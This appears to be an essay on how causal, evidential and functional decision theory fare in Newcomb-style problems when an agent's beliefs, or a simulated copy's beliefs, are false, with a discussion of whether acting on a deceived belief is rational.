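# How decision theories fare when an agent's beliefs about its situation are false

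## Causal, evidential and functional decision theory, and what a false belief does to them

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a decision theory as a rule that takes an agent's options, probabilities and values as input and returns a recommendation of which act to choose. The probabilities represent the agent's degrees of belief, called credences, and the values represent its aims as utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome.

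A decision theory takes an agent's beliefs as given, whether or not they are true. If a walker is sure that a rotten bridge will bear her weight, every theory in the literature makes the same bad recommendation, and nobody blames the theory. Other false beliefs can lead a person who follows one theory to a ruinous choice without changing the choice of a person who follows another.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act she expects to cause the best outcome. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), she should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs, whether in her own head or in a computer that simulates her. A false belief here is a confident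 but mistaken belief about the payoffs, someone who predicts her, her own place in events or herself.

### Three ways to suppose an act

Followers of all three theories maximise expected utility. For each act they multiply the utility of every possible outcome by the probability that it would come about if they did the act, add up the products, and take the act with the highest sum. The disagreement is over the word "if". Write x for what the agent has observed and U(o) for the utility of outcome o. The value of an act a is then a sum over all outcomes:

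- EDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | act = a, x) · U(o)
- CDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | do(act = a), x) · U(o)
- FDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | do(output of my procedure on x = a)) · U(o)

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent adds "I do a" to her beliefs, as if she had just learned it, and looks at how likely each outcome has become. CDT uses an intervention, written with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator. The agent sets the act to a, recalculates whatever the act causally affects, and leaves everything else unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. On hearing that someone had picked the $1, one might infer that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. If one instead imagines intervening to make her pick the $1, she is $99 poorer.

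FDT also works by intervention, but on the output of the decision procedure. Anything that depends on that output changes with it, including the result of any simulation that runs the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, yet it makes little sense to imagine the correct answer changing on one but not the other.

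*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the three formulas. EDT conditions on the decision, CDT intervenes on the decision, and FDT intervenes on the decision rule behind it. In the paper's version of FDT, as in the one above, the agent uses her observation x only to identify which output she is now choosing, not to rule out possibilities. In effect, she chooses part of a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation.

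The same paper describes what evidence an agent would need to get the probabilities right, and here the theories start to differ in their exposure to error. An EDT agent needs only to watch similar agents face the problem and record what they did and what they got. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts in a way no predictor could have foreseen. Nobody has a comparable method for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out what depends on a procedure's output perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

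### Newcomb's problem when the beliefs are true

The standard test case comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put the $1,000,000 in B only if she expected one-boxing. The predictor has been right 99% of the time, and she can no longer change what is in the boxes.

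| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility equals dollars, an EDT agent values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. These are also the averages that one-boxers and two-boxers would collect over many rounds with such a predictor. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first figure as $999,000 at one point, but later give $990,000 for the FDT agent.)

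If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxers average p × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxers therefore lead by (2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is zero at p = 0.5005.

| Accuracy of the predictor | One-boxers average | Two-boxers average | Lead of one-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
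| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 | $899,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 1/1000. He defined reliability as the agent's own estimate. This matters a good deal when the estimate can be wrong, because the agent's choice depends on the estimate, while its expected payoff depends on the predictor's actual reliability.

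### Wrong about how good the predictor is

Suppose first that the agent believes the predictor is right 99% of the time, but it actually tosses a coin to decide whether to fill B. The EDT agent does the calculation above and takes one box. B is full half the time whatever agents like her do, because the coin toss doesn't depend on their choices. She averages $500,000 where two-boxing would have averaged $501,000, so her false belief costs her $1,000.

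In the reverse case, the predictor is 99% accurate, but the agent believes the predictor guesses by tossing a coin. She calculates an expected $500,000 from taking one box and $501,000 from taking two, so she takes both. The predictor has foreseen this choice, taking her false belief into account, so B is almost always empty. Agents in her position average $11,000, which is $979,000 less than the $990,000 that one-boxers average.

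Many errors between these two cases do no harm. An EDT agent who puts the accuracy at 60% when it is 99% still takes one box. Her error does harm only if her estimate and the true accuracy fall on opposite sides of 50.05%. She therefore needs very little trust in the predictor to one-box. If she is unsure whether she faces the 99% predictor or the coin-tosser, and her own choice tells her nothing about which, one-boxing has the higher value when her credence in the 99% predictor exceeds 1 in 980.

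Wrongly trusting a predictor can also lead to a large loss. If the supposed expert were right only 1% of the time, an EDT agent who trusted her would average $10,000, instead of the $991,000 she would average by taking both boxes. When the stakes are more even, wrongly trusting and wrongly distrusting lead to losses of similar size. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, since Lewis argued that it is Newcomb's problem with another person in the predictor's place. In the version in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners who both confess get five years each; if both stay silent, they get one year each; if only one confesses, she goes free and her partner gets eight. An agent who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does expects 4 years from confessing and 2.4 from silence, so under EDT she stays silent, as she would at any confidence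 above two thirds. If the partner in fact confesses at random half the time, her silence adds 2 years to her average sentence (4.5 instead of 2.5). If the partner really is 80% likely to choose as she does, but she believes their choices match only by chance, she confesses and serves an average of 1.6 years more than if she had stayed silent. The ratio of 979 to 1 between the two losses in Newcomb's problem comes from the size of the two prizes, and EDT itself does not favor one error over the other.

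### Why the causal theorist's choice stays put

A CDT agent would take both boxes in every Newcomb case so far. When she imagines taking one box, she changes only her act and what it causes. Her act does not affect the content of B, so her credence c that B is full stays the same. One-boxing is then worth c × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth c × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever the value of c or the predictor's accuracy. Schwarz points out in his textbook that one can reach this verdict from the payoff table without any probabilities. Lewis accordingly held that taking the thousand is rational however reliable the predictor is.

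So no false belief about accuracy can change what she does here. Whether that counts as protection depends on what one thinks she loses by two-boxing. When all her beliefs are true and the predictor is 99% accurate, she averages $11,000, which is $979,000 less than one-boxers average. Critics of CDT say she throws that money away. Causal theorists answer that two-boxers were never offered the million, because B was already empty when they walked in and taking it alone would have left them with nothing. On their view, one-boxing always costs exactly $1,000, however accurate the predictor is. They accept the $979,000 as a difference between two groups of people, but deny that it measures what any one person gave up.

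Schwarz's textbook gives an argument for taking both boxes. A friend who has seen inside B will signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whether B is empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without looking at the signal, or even without having such a friend. One-boxers reply that people who reason this way nearly always find B empty. Philosophers have been at this impasse for over fifty years.

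CDT agents have their own weakness, which is false beliefs about causes. Suppose the agent wrongly thinks that a trapdoor empties B when anyone touches A. If she is at all confident that B is full, she will take only B and forgo $1,000. If the trapdoor exists and she does not know about it, she will try to take both boxes and can lose the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a more everyday mistake of this kind. A student reasons that he will either pass or fail and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, but he overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing.

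### A simulated procedure and a gene

An FDT agent needs to know how the predictor makes its predictions as well as how often they are right.

If the predictor runs the agent's decision procedure, or an accurate model of it, then fixing the procedure's output also fixes the forecast. The probability that B is full is 0.99 if the output is "one box" and 0.01 if it is "both". The expected payoffs are therefore the same as the EDT agent's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the FDT agent takes one box.

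In another version of the problem, the predictor uses a blood test instead of a simulation. *Did EDT get it right all along?* credits this case to Caspar Oesterheld, who called it the Two-Boxing Gene. Most people who two-box carry a certain gene, and most one-boxers lack it. The predictor looks only at the agent's DNA and fills B if the gene is absent. The correlation is strong enough that the predictor is again 99% accurate. An EDT agent sees the same conditional probabilities as before and takes one box. An FDT agent, on the simplest reading of the case, takes both. Her decision procedure did not determine her DNA, so when she imagines it giving a different output, the gene and the content of B stay the same. Like the CDT agent, she calculates that two-boxing is better by $1,000.

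This makes her vulnerable to a mistake that does not affect an EDT agent with the same statistics. Suppose she knows that the predictor is 99% accurate but believes that it reads genes, when in fact it simulates her. She two-boxes, the simulation does too, and she averages $11,000 instead of $990,000. If she instead mistakes a gene test for a simulation, she one-boxes and forgoes $1,000. These losses match those of the EDT agent who was wrong about accuracy, although here her beliefs about accuracy are correct.

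William MacAskill objects, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that FDT does not recommend one-boxing in most instances of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing is supposed to be a main reason for adopting the theory. The objection has force against anyone who wants to one-box in every instance, since a predictor can be accurate by relying on a gene or an accent, without containing anything like the agent's reasoning. A defender can reply that FDT agents should two-box in such cases, for the same reason that they should not give up a pleasure merely because it correlates with an illness.

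The gene case is also less clean than it looks, because nobody has said where the correlation comes from. A comment under *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* works through the possibilities for updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. If followers of that theory one-box, the genes that correlate with two-boxing will be those that produce compulsions or other ways of deciding. If its followers two-box, those genes will also include ones that lead people to adopt the theory. Then the agent's decision procedure has some bearing on what the blood test finds, and the answer depends on how the predictor picked the gene. So an FDT agent can know the test and its success rate and still be unsure what depends on her.

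A deeper problem is that an FDT agent evaluating an option has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function returns something it does not. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. A sympathetic reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, concedes that FDT has problems with its definitions but argues that well-defined variants are possible. Until somebody settles on one, it is not always clear which belief about dependence would count as true.

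The EDT agent may also be wrong to trust the gene as a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an older problem with the same structure, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer but does not cause it. They say the problem is unfair to an EDT agent because the probabilities she is given are false. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, with or without the lesion, and the correlation would vanish. It can hold only among people who decide differently from her, and the problem requires that she not know this. Likewise, if everyone who took the blood test followed EDT and believed the published figures, they would all one-box and the gene would predict nothing. At least part of what critics blame on EDT here seems to result from using a statistic from the wrong population.

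### False belief, bad luck and an unlikely truth

An agent can do badly for reasons other than a false belief, and arguments about decision theory often blur them.

Suppose an agent correctly believes that the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxes, and finds B empty. She was unlucky, since her belief implied a 1% chance of this outcome. But it can be hard for her to tell bad luck from a false belief. A one-boxer has a 50% chance of finding B empty if the predictor is only tossing a coin, compared with 1% if it is 99% accurate. So if she began with a 1% suspicion of fraud, she should now raise it to about one third. That is reason to worry, but it does not show that her belief was false.

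The case is different when the unlikely event happens before the choice and the agent knows it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish damaging material, at a cost to the victim of $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the victim will pay, and wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. Agents whose policy is to pay always get the blackmail letter and lose $1,000. Agents whose policy is to refuse get it 0.09% of the time and lose $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after she gets the letter. Refusing is then certain to cost her $1,000,000, whereas an agent following CDT or EDT would pay the $1,000. Better information would not prevent her loss, because she already knows that the program is running and that the blackmailer misjudged her. Schwarz calls refusing in a similar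 case insane, but admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

Whether an agent "did badly" also depends on the standard used. Schwarz's textbook distinguishes what a person ought to do in light of her beliefs from what she ought to do in light of all the facts, and illustrates the difference with miners trapped in one of two shafts. In light of the facts, a rescuer ought to block the shaft the miners are in, but if she doesn't know where they are, she should arguably block neither.

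In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent who trusts a coin-tosser chooses correctly by her own beliefs and theory, and half the time she leaves with a million dollars. Someone who wrongly dismisses a 99% accurate predictor will leave with $1,001,000, the highest prize on offer, in one round out of a hundred on average. The payoff from a single round is thus a poor guide to whether a belief did harm. The figures of $1,000 and $979,000 come from averaging over the true probabilities, so they measure the expected loss from the error.

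Even that standard is not neutral between the theories, as the causal theorist's objection about groups of people showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by Bacon (2022) that only following CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, which he thinks should guide action. The $990,000 average that one-boxers cite is a different quantity.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is superior only when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the problem is fair, meaning roughly that it rewards agents for what they do and not for the theory they hold. They add that giving an agent a model of checkers when she is playing chess would reveal little about her skill at deciding. Schwarz, quoting their condition about accurate beliefs, put two question marks after it. The checkers remark is right if the aim is to grade a single choice against the beliefs behind it, but it is less help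 to someone deciding which theory to rely on when her beliefs may be wrong. A player who mistakes chess for checkers will play badly by any rule, whereas mistaking a 99% accurate predictor for a coin-tosser turns an EDT agent from a one-boxer into a two-boxer and makes no difference to what a CDT agent does.

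## A lie about which of two options pays

Someone tells an agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing. He is lying, and the payoffs are the other way round. This case comes from a comment under the 2026 post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* and involves no predictor or simulation. If the agent believes him, her expected payoff is $10 from A and $0 from B under CDT, EDT and FDT, so all three recommend A and she gets nothing.

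The comment also describes "Bad Decision Theory", which picks the opposite of whatever CDT picks. It does better here, because an agent who follows it hears the same lie, takes B and gets $10. The commenter used this rule to argue that if problems may include deception of this kind, any theory, even a silly one, can win on a suitably chosen problem. For that reason the post compares theories only on problems where the agent knows in advance how the situation works.

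### Two worlds she cannot tell apart

In one world, the speaker tells the truth and A pays $10. In another, he says the same words in the same tone, but he is lying and B pays. If the agent has the same evidence in both worlds and forms the same beliefs from it, a decision theory recommends the same act in both, because it uses only her beliefs and aims.

| | Honest world | Lying world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
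| Take A | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Take B | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Take A with probability q | $10 × q | $10 × (1 − q) | $10 |

Every row adds up to $10, so the contrarian gains exactly as much when she is lied to as she loses when she is told the truth. Tossing a coin doesn't help either.

Adding up the rows gives the two worlds equal weight, but the agent may have reason to think one is likelier. Let p be her credence that the report is true. Then A has an expected value of $10p and B has an expected value of $10(1 − p), so A is better whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.9, she expects $9 from A and $1 from B. At p = 0.3, she expects $3 from A and $7 from B, and all three theories recommend B. Which option is better depends only on p, a belief the agent has before she applies her decision theory.

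Being contrarian is different from being suspicious. A suspicious agent has a low p, so under CDT she takes B. The contrarian does the opposite of CDT at every p, so she profits only when she believes the lie. If a friend warns her about the liar, she takes A and gets nothing.

The contrarian does much worse than the CDT agent if the game is repeated. Suppose there are ten rounds with one speaker who either always lies or always tells the truth, and the agent sees what she has won after each round. If the speaker is a liar, a trusting CDT agent loses the first round, learns that he lies, and wins the other nine, for $90. The contrarian wins the first round and learns the same thing, but then keeps choosing the option she knows is empty, so she ends with $10. If the speaker is honest, the CDT agent wins $100 and the contrarian nothing. The tie in the table holds only for a single choice without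 feedback, because after one round the evidence in the two worlds differs and a sensible rule can use it.

A wrong estimate of how often such speakers are honest does harm only if the estimate and the true rate fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as with the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The threshold here is one half because the stakes are even. If speakers like this one are honest 20% of the time and the agent thinks the rate is 90%, or even 55%, she takes A and averages $2 instead of the $8 she would average by taking B.

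The tie also requires that the payoffs mirror each other and that there are only two options, since a third that paid something in both worlds could have a higher total. Suppose instead that B pays $1,000 if the speaker is lying and still nothing if he is honest. B now totals $1,000 against $10 for A, and it is the better choice unless p is above 1000/1010, or about 99%. The contrarian doesn't benefit from these uneven stakes, because CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend B at any credence below that threshold, so she takes A.

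### Where the credence comes from

Nothing in the argument determines what p should be. The post likens the situation to "no-free-lunch" theorems, which say roughly that no method beats the others when one averages over every possible problem. Its advice to anyone who runs into such a theorem is to get a prior, an initial view of which problems are likely. (How to weight problems when comparing decision theories is a separate matter.)

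The post also suggests that far-fetched deceptions cancel out. Perhaps everyone else is a front for a being in a higher dimension who secretly loves torture, but perhaps the being hates it and is only playing a part, so neither possibility should affect how we treat people. That seems right when nothing favours one fantasy over its opposite, but there is usually some evidence about ordinary lies. If the speaker keeps whatever money the agent leaves behind, he has a motive to mislead her, and she should lower p before she chooses.

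One reader in the discussion thought that people could ignore deceptive problems because they rarely meet them. The same reader asked why AI systems, which may well meet such problems, should assume that their priors are accurate. In the two-option case, a system that trusts too easily needs a better estimate of p. If it switched to a contrarian decision theory instead, it would lose $10 every time somebody told it the truth.

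### Whether the deceived agent chose irrationally

Most people would say that the agent who took A made a reasonable choice and that somebody cheated her. Juan Comesaña's *A Plea for Falsehoods* defends this kind of judgement with a short argument. If someone acts rationally on a belief, it is rational for her to hold that belief. People sometimes act rationally on false beliefs. So it can be rational to believe a falsehood.

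His main example is about meeting a friend who has said he will go to the movies if it rains and to the park if it doesn't. The forecast gives a 90% chance of rain. Meeting him is worth 9 in either place, being alone in the park is worth 8, and being alone at the movies is worth 1.

| | Rain, friend at the movies (0.9) | No rain, friend in the park (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the park | 8 | 9 | 8.1 |
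| Go to the movies | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

She goes to the movies. If it stays dry, which she had given a 10% chance, she sits there alone, and everyone agrees that she was rational but unlucky. But it may also rain as forecast while the friend goes to the park anyway, a case that her table has no column for. Comesaña starts from the premise that this second mishap counts no more against her rationality than the first.

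The swapped-payoff case also goes wrong because the agent's decision table is missing a column. Decision theorists usually talk about credences, but Comesaña points out that outright beliefs (or credences of 1) still determine which states get a column. Nobody includes a column for every logical possibility, such as being abducted by aliens on the way to the movies. If the agent simply believes the speaker, its table has only one column, in which A pays $10, so every theory picks A.

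Comesaña requires the belief itself to be rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that even an irrational belief could make an act rational, as long as the belief would give the person sufficient reason for the act if it were true. On that view, it is rational for someone to go to the movies because she believes a Ouija board that said her friend would be there. Comesaña disagrees. To explain what would be rational for someone with such a belief, he separates the act that her evidence supports from the basis on which she does it. If her friend also told her he would be there, but she believes it only because of the board, then going to the movies is the rational thing to do, but she doesn't do it rationally. She can fix this by basing her belief on what her friend told her.

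### The knowledge-first view

The main opposition comes from Timothy Williamson, who argues in *Should Knowledge Come First?* (2014) that epistemology should start from knowledge, without trying to analyse it into belief, truth and some further ingredient. He holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. According to Cohen and Comesaña's *Rationality and Truth*, he also holds that a belief is rational only if it amounts to knowledge. Nobody can know a falsehood, so on this view the agent's belief that A pays $10 was irrational, however convincing the lie was.

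If he is right, the argument from two worlds goes wrong at its first step. In the honest world, the agent can learn from the speaker that A pays $10, which becomes part of her evidence. In the lying world, she knows only that the speaker said so. Her evidence therefore differs between the two worlds, even though she cannot notice any difference.

Because the payoffs are mirrored, whether the deceived agent is certain hardly matters to what she should do. If reports like the one she received are true 90% of the time, she should have a credence of 0.9 that A pays, which gives A an expected value of $9 and B an expected value of $1. Williamson would fault her for being certain, but taking A is still the rational choice.

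The disagreement matters in practice when the stakes are uneven. Suppose B pays $1,000 if the speaker is lying, and a person can gain knowledge from testimony that is 90% reliable. In the honest world, the agent knows that A pays $10, so her credence that A pays should be 1 and she should take A. In the lying world, her credence should be 0.9, so B has an expected value of $100 and she should take B. An agent who followed this advice would win the larger prize in both worlds, which no rule based on what she can notice could achieve. But she can't follow it, because she can't tell which credence she ought to have.

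Comesaña makes the same objection with the movies example. If the friend's word is 90% reliable and the agent doesn't know that he is telling the truth, she should go to the park, which has an expected utility of 8.18 against 7.56 for the movies. If she does know it, she should go to the movies, by 8.2 to 8.1. The two options are equally good when his reliability is about 98.6%. Comesaña imagines questioning a perfect follower of Williamson's theory who sets off for the park. The follower agrees that rain is likely and that her friend is exceptionally honest, but she can't say why she doesn't take him at his word.

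This objection rests on the principle that a fact can affect what is rational for someone only if she could rationally believe, in her circumstances, that it holds. The victim of a good lie cannot rationally believe that she is being deceived. Srinivasan (2015) offers a reason for caution. If people lack perfect access to their own minds, then no norm can guide action perfectly, even one concerned only with mental states, and people will sometimes violate any norm blamelessly. Comesaña's complaint is that in some circumstances it would be irrational to follow the knowledge rule at all, and he says this doesn't amount to asking for infallibility. His position seems to me the stronger one about lies, since every successful lie creates such circumstances.

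### Excuses, and what the victim should have believed

Knowledge-first philosophers can still distinguish the victim of a clever lie from someone who would believe anything. Williamson's primary norm is to believe what one's evidence sufficiently supports, his secondary norm is to be disposed to do so, and his tertiary norm is to do what someone with that disposition would do in one's place. The deceived agent breaks the primary norm but can satisfy the other two, which gives her an excuse. *A justification for excuses* likewise argues that whatever is good about her false belief is what an excuse requires, and doesn't show that the belief was justified.

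To show that the tertiary norm gives only an excuse, Williamson needs cases where someone satisfies it but is plainly unjustified. In one of his cases, a brain scrambler makes a person reason fallaciously to a conclusion that goes strongly against her evidence. Cohen and Comesaña reply that the scrambler damages her rationality, whereas an undetectable change in her surroundings does not. Dykstra argues in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* that the people in Williamson's cases of unjustified belief don't satisfy the tertiary norm once it is stated more carefully. These replies are persuasive for the agent who took A, because the liar changed what she heard without impairing her reasoning.

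Cohen and Comesaña also ask what a deceived person should believe instead. Alan and Bernard, who live far apart, each wake up to wet ground and infer that it rained. Alan is right, but Bernard's ground is wet because children were playing with hoses. If Bernard's belief is irrational, believing that it stayed dry is hardly rational either, since he has no evidence for it. If he ought to suspend judgement instead, he would have to guess that his evidence is misleading. If no attitude is rational for him, people face such dilemmas many times a day, for instance whenever a child has taken their car keys.

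Williamson argues that a norm requiring truth explains why a false belief seems defective, while his opponents need a second norm to explain it. Cohen and Comesaña accept that a false belief is incorrect, but deny that it must therefore be irrational. A pianist may play a sonata incorrectly for artistic effect without doing anything she ought not to do. Williamson also objects that if evidence can be false, it can rule out truths, a consequence Comesaña accepts.

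That concession matters to an agent who might be lied to. Comesaña identifies evidence with what a person rationally believes without inferring it from something else, and he leaves open whether beliefs based on testimony are of this kind. If they are, the false report becomes part of the agent's evidence. Her credence in it is then 1, and she will take A even when B would pay $1,000 if the speaker were lying. If she instead has to infer that the report is true from the fact that the speaker made it, her credence can be 0.9, which allows for a lie, and she can take B. Her choice may be rational in either case.

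According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that even a false belief can warrant action if its justification is as good as knowledge would require. They also hold that if someone is justified in believing a proposition, it is warranted enough to justify her in any act. It seems to follow that an agent who is 90% confident in the speaker isn't justified in believing him outright when B might pay $1,000, since she shouldn't stake that much on his word.

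Part of the dispute may be about the word "rational". Williamson (2017), in *Ambiguous Rationality*, says that the question of what it is rational to believe has more than one reading, one of which concerns only what a person's evidence supports. The contrarian isn't rational on any of the readings discussed here. In the lying world she takes B, the option that pays, even though she wants the money and believes that A pays $10. She neither knows that B pays nor has any reason to believe it.

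## A predictor that deceives the copy it simulates

In the two-option case, the person who hears the lie also loses the money. A predictor that works by simulation can instead lie to its copy of the agent, and the agent then loses money even though she knows the truth about her situation.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives this example in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* to answer the claim that people who follow FDT end up with the most utility. A predictor works out what an agent would do in Newcomb's problem and then offers her a single box. The box holds $1,000,000 if she would two-box and nothing if she would one-box, so only two-boxers get the money.

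He doesn't say how the predictor finds out. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to him, supplies a mechanism, restores the visible $1,000 and calls the case Newcomb's Revenge. It calls the ordinary predictor Omega and the new one Omicron. Omicron runs a copy of the agent and tells the copy that it is Omega and that this is the ordinary Newcomb problem. Omicron puts $1,000,000 in box B if the copy takes both boxes, and leaves B empty if the copy takes only B. It then truthfully tells the agent herself which game she is in and lets her choose.

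| | Agent takes both boxes | Agent takes only B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy took both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Copy took only B | $1,000 | $0 |

The agent might as well take both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what the copy did. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend this, at least if she already knows how she would answer the ordinary problem. The agents' payoffs therefore differ only because their copies choose differently. A CDT copy takes both boxes, as CDT agents do in Newcomb's problem, so the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. An FDT copy takes only B because it thinks it is facing a predictor that simulates it, so the FDT agent gets $1,000. The EDT agent also gets $1,000, since her copy takes only B too.

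### Newcomb's Apology

The post pairs Revenge with a mirror case called Newcomb's Apology. The predictor again runs a copy that believes it is in the ordinary problem, but this time it fills B if the copy takes one box. The agent again knows which game she is in and takes both boxes. With a perfect simulation, the results are:

| | FDT or EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
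| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Apology, the FDT agent does $1,000 better than in Newcomb's problem, because the copy has already earned her the million by leaving the small prize alone and she can now pick up the small prize as well. The copy has exactly the same false belief as in Revenge. The belief costs her a million dollars in one case and makes her richer in the other, depending on what the predictor does with the copy's answer. (Whether the two cases cancel when someone compares the theories is a further matter.)

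### The copy's belief and the agent's

The FDT agent in Revenge has no false beliefs when she makes her choice. She knows who Omicron is, what it did and what the boxes could contain. Her reasoning contains no mistakes either, yet she leaves with $1,000. The copy falsely believes that if it takes one box, the person outside will get a full box.

An FDT agent chooses an output only for what she has observed, which here is "this is Newcomb's Revenge". The copy observed "this is Newcomb's problem", and the procedure can return a different output for that input. So when she imagines her procedure giving Omicron a different answer, the copy's answer, which is the one that mattered, stays the same.

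The condition that an FDT agent's beliefs be accurate therefore has to cover the copy's beliefs as well as her own.

An agent can't protect herself from this trick by planning ahead. If she had heard about Omicron last week, she could have resolved to take both boxes whenever anyone announces Newcomb's problem, but a faithful copy has her memories, so it would have known about Omicron too. To deceive the copy, Omicron has to make it from the agent as she was before she learned of Revenge, or else remove what she knew. The trick therefore depends on her not knowing something when her answer to Newcomb's problem still mattered, even though she knows everything by the time she collects the money.

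### When every copy knows which problems exist

The post requires an agent to know in advance how her situation works, including what kinds of simulation someone might put her in. She may be unsure which of two identical-looking situations she is in, as long as she assigns the right probability to each. Newcomb's Revenge doesn't meet this requirement, because the copy doesn't know that Revenge exists.

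Now suppose that Revenge is the only problem anyone will ever face and that every copy knows this. The FDT agent must choose what to do on hearing "this is Newcomb's problem" and what to do on hearing "this is Newcomb's Revenge". The four cells of the first table give the results of the four possible policies. The best policy is to take both boxes after either announcement, so FDT recommends it, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000, as the CDT agent does.

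So an FDT agent has no general preference for taking one box. She one-boxes in the ordinary problem because that output fills the box, and she stops when it would empty the box. If Apology were the only problem, an informed FDT agent would one-box as a copy and two-box as herself, again for $1,001,000. (What a CDT agent does once she suspects that she may be a copy is a separate question, because a copy's choice does cause the box to be full or empty.)

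### How likely Revenge has to be

The case is harder when several of these problems exist and an agent who hears "this is Newcomb's problem" can't tell whether she is facing Omega or is a copy inside Omicron's simulation. Her procedure must then give the same answer in all of them.

Let q, r and s be the weights on Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology. These can be her credences about which problem the person outside the simulation really faces. They attach to problems and not to runs of her procedure, so Newcomb's problem doesn't count double just because both she and her copy hear the announcement there. In Revenge and Apology, the person outside takes both boxes anyway. The only open question is how to answer the announcement of Newcomb's problem, and the two policies have these expected payoffs:

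- One-box: 1,000,000q + 1,000r + 1,001,000s
- Two-box: 1,000q + 1,001,000r + 1,000s

One-boxing is ahead by 999,000q − 1,000,000r + 1,000,000s. Dividing by a million shows that it is the better policy when

0.999q + s > r.

| Newcomb (q) | Revenge (r) | Apology (s) | One-boxing averages | Two-boxing averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | $900,100 | $101,000 |
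| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | $400,700 | $601,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $600,800 | $401,000 |

She should change her answer only if Revenge is at least about as likely as the other two problems combined. The factor is 0.999 rather than 1 because a one-boxer gives up the small prize in Newcomb's problem but not in the other two. The threshold hardly changes if the predictor is 99% accurate, in which case the condition becomes 0.979q + 0.98s > 0.98r.

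Only the ratios between the weights matter, so she can't ignore Revenge just because all three problems are far-fetched. She still has to consider which of them is more likely. If Newcomb's problem has a one in a billion chance of coming up, Revenge has a two in a billion chance, and Apology is ruled out, she should still take both boxes when she hears the announcement.

She can't avoid the threshold by tossing a coin. If every run of her procedure tosses its own coin, she averages $500,500 in Newcomb's problem and $501,000 in each of the other two. That narrows the range of results, but whatever the weights are, at least one of the two fixed answers averages as much or more.

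A CDT agent who doesn't suspect that she is a copy takes both boxes whatever the weights. She does very well where Revenge is common. Elsewhere she averages far less than a one-boxer, although a causal theorist would deny, as in the original problem, that her choice lost her the difference. An FDT agent in Revenge can make the same defence, because Box B was already empty when Omicron spoke to her and nothing she could have done then would have won her the million. Bentham's Bulldog uses the case only to show that getting rich in one chosen problem doesn't settle which theory is right.

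### Losing to Omicron with true beliefs

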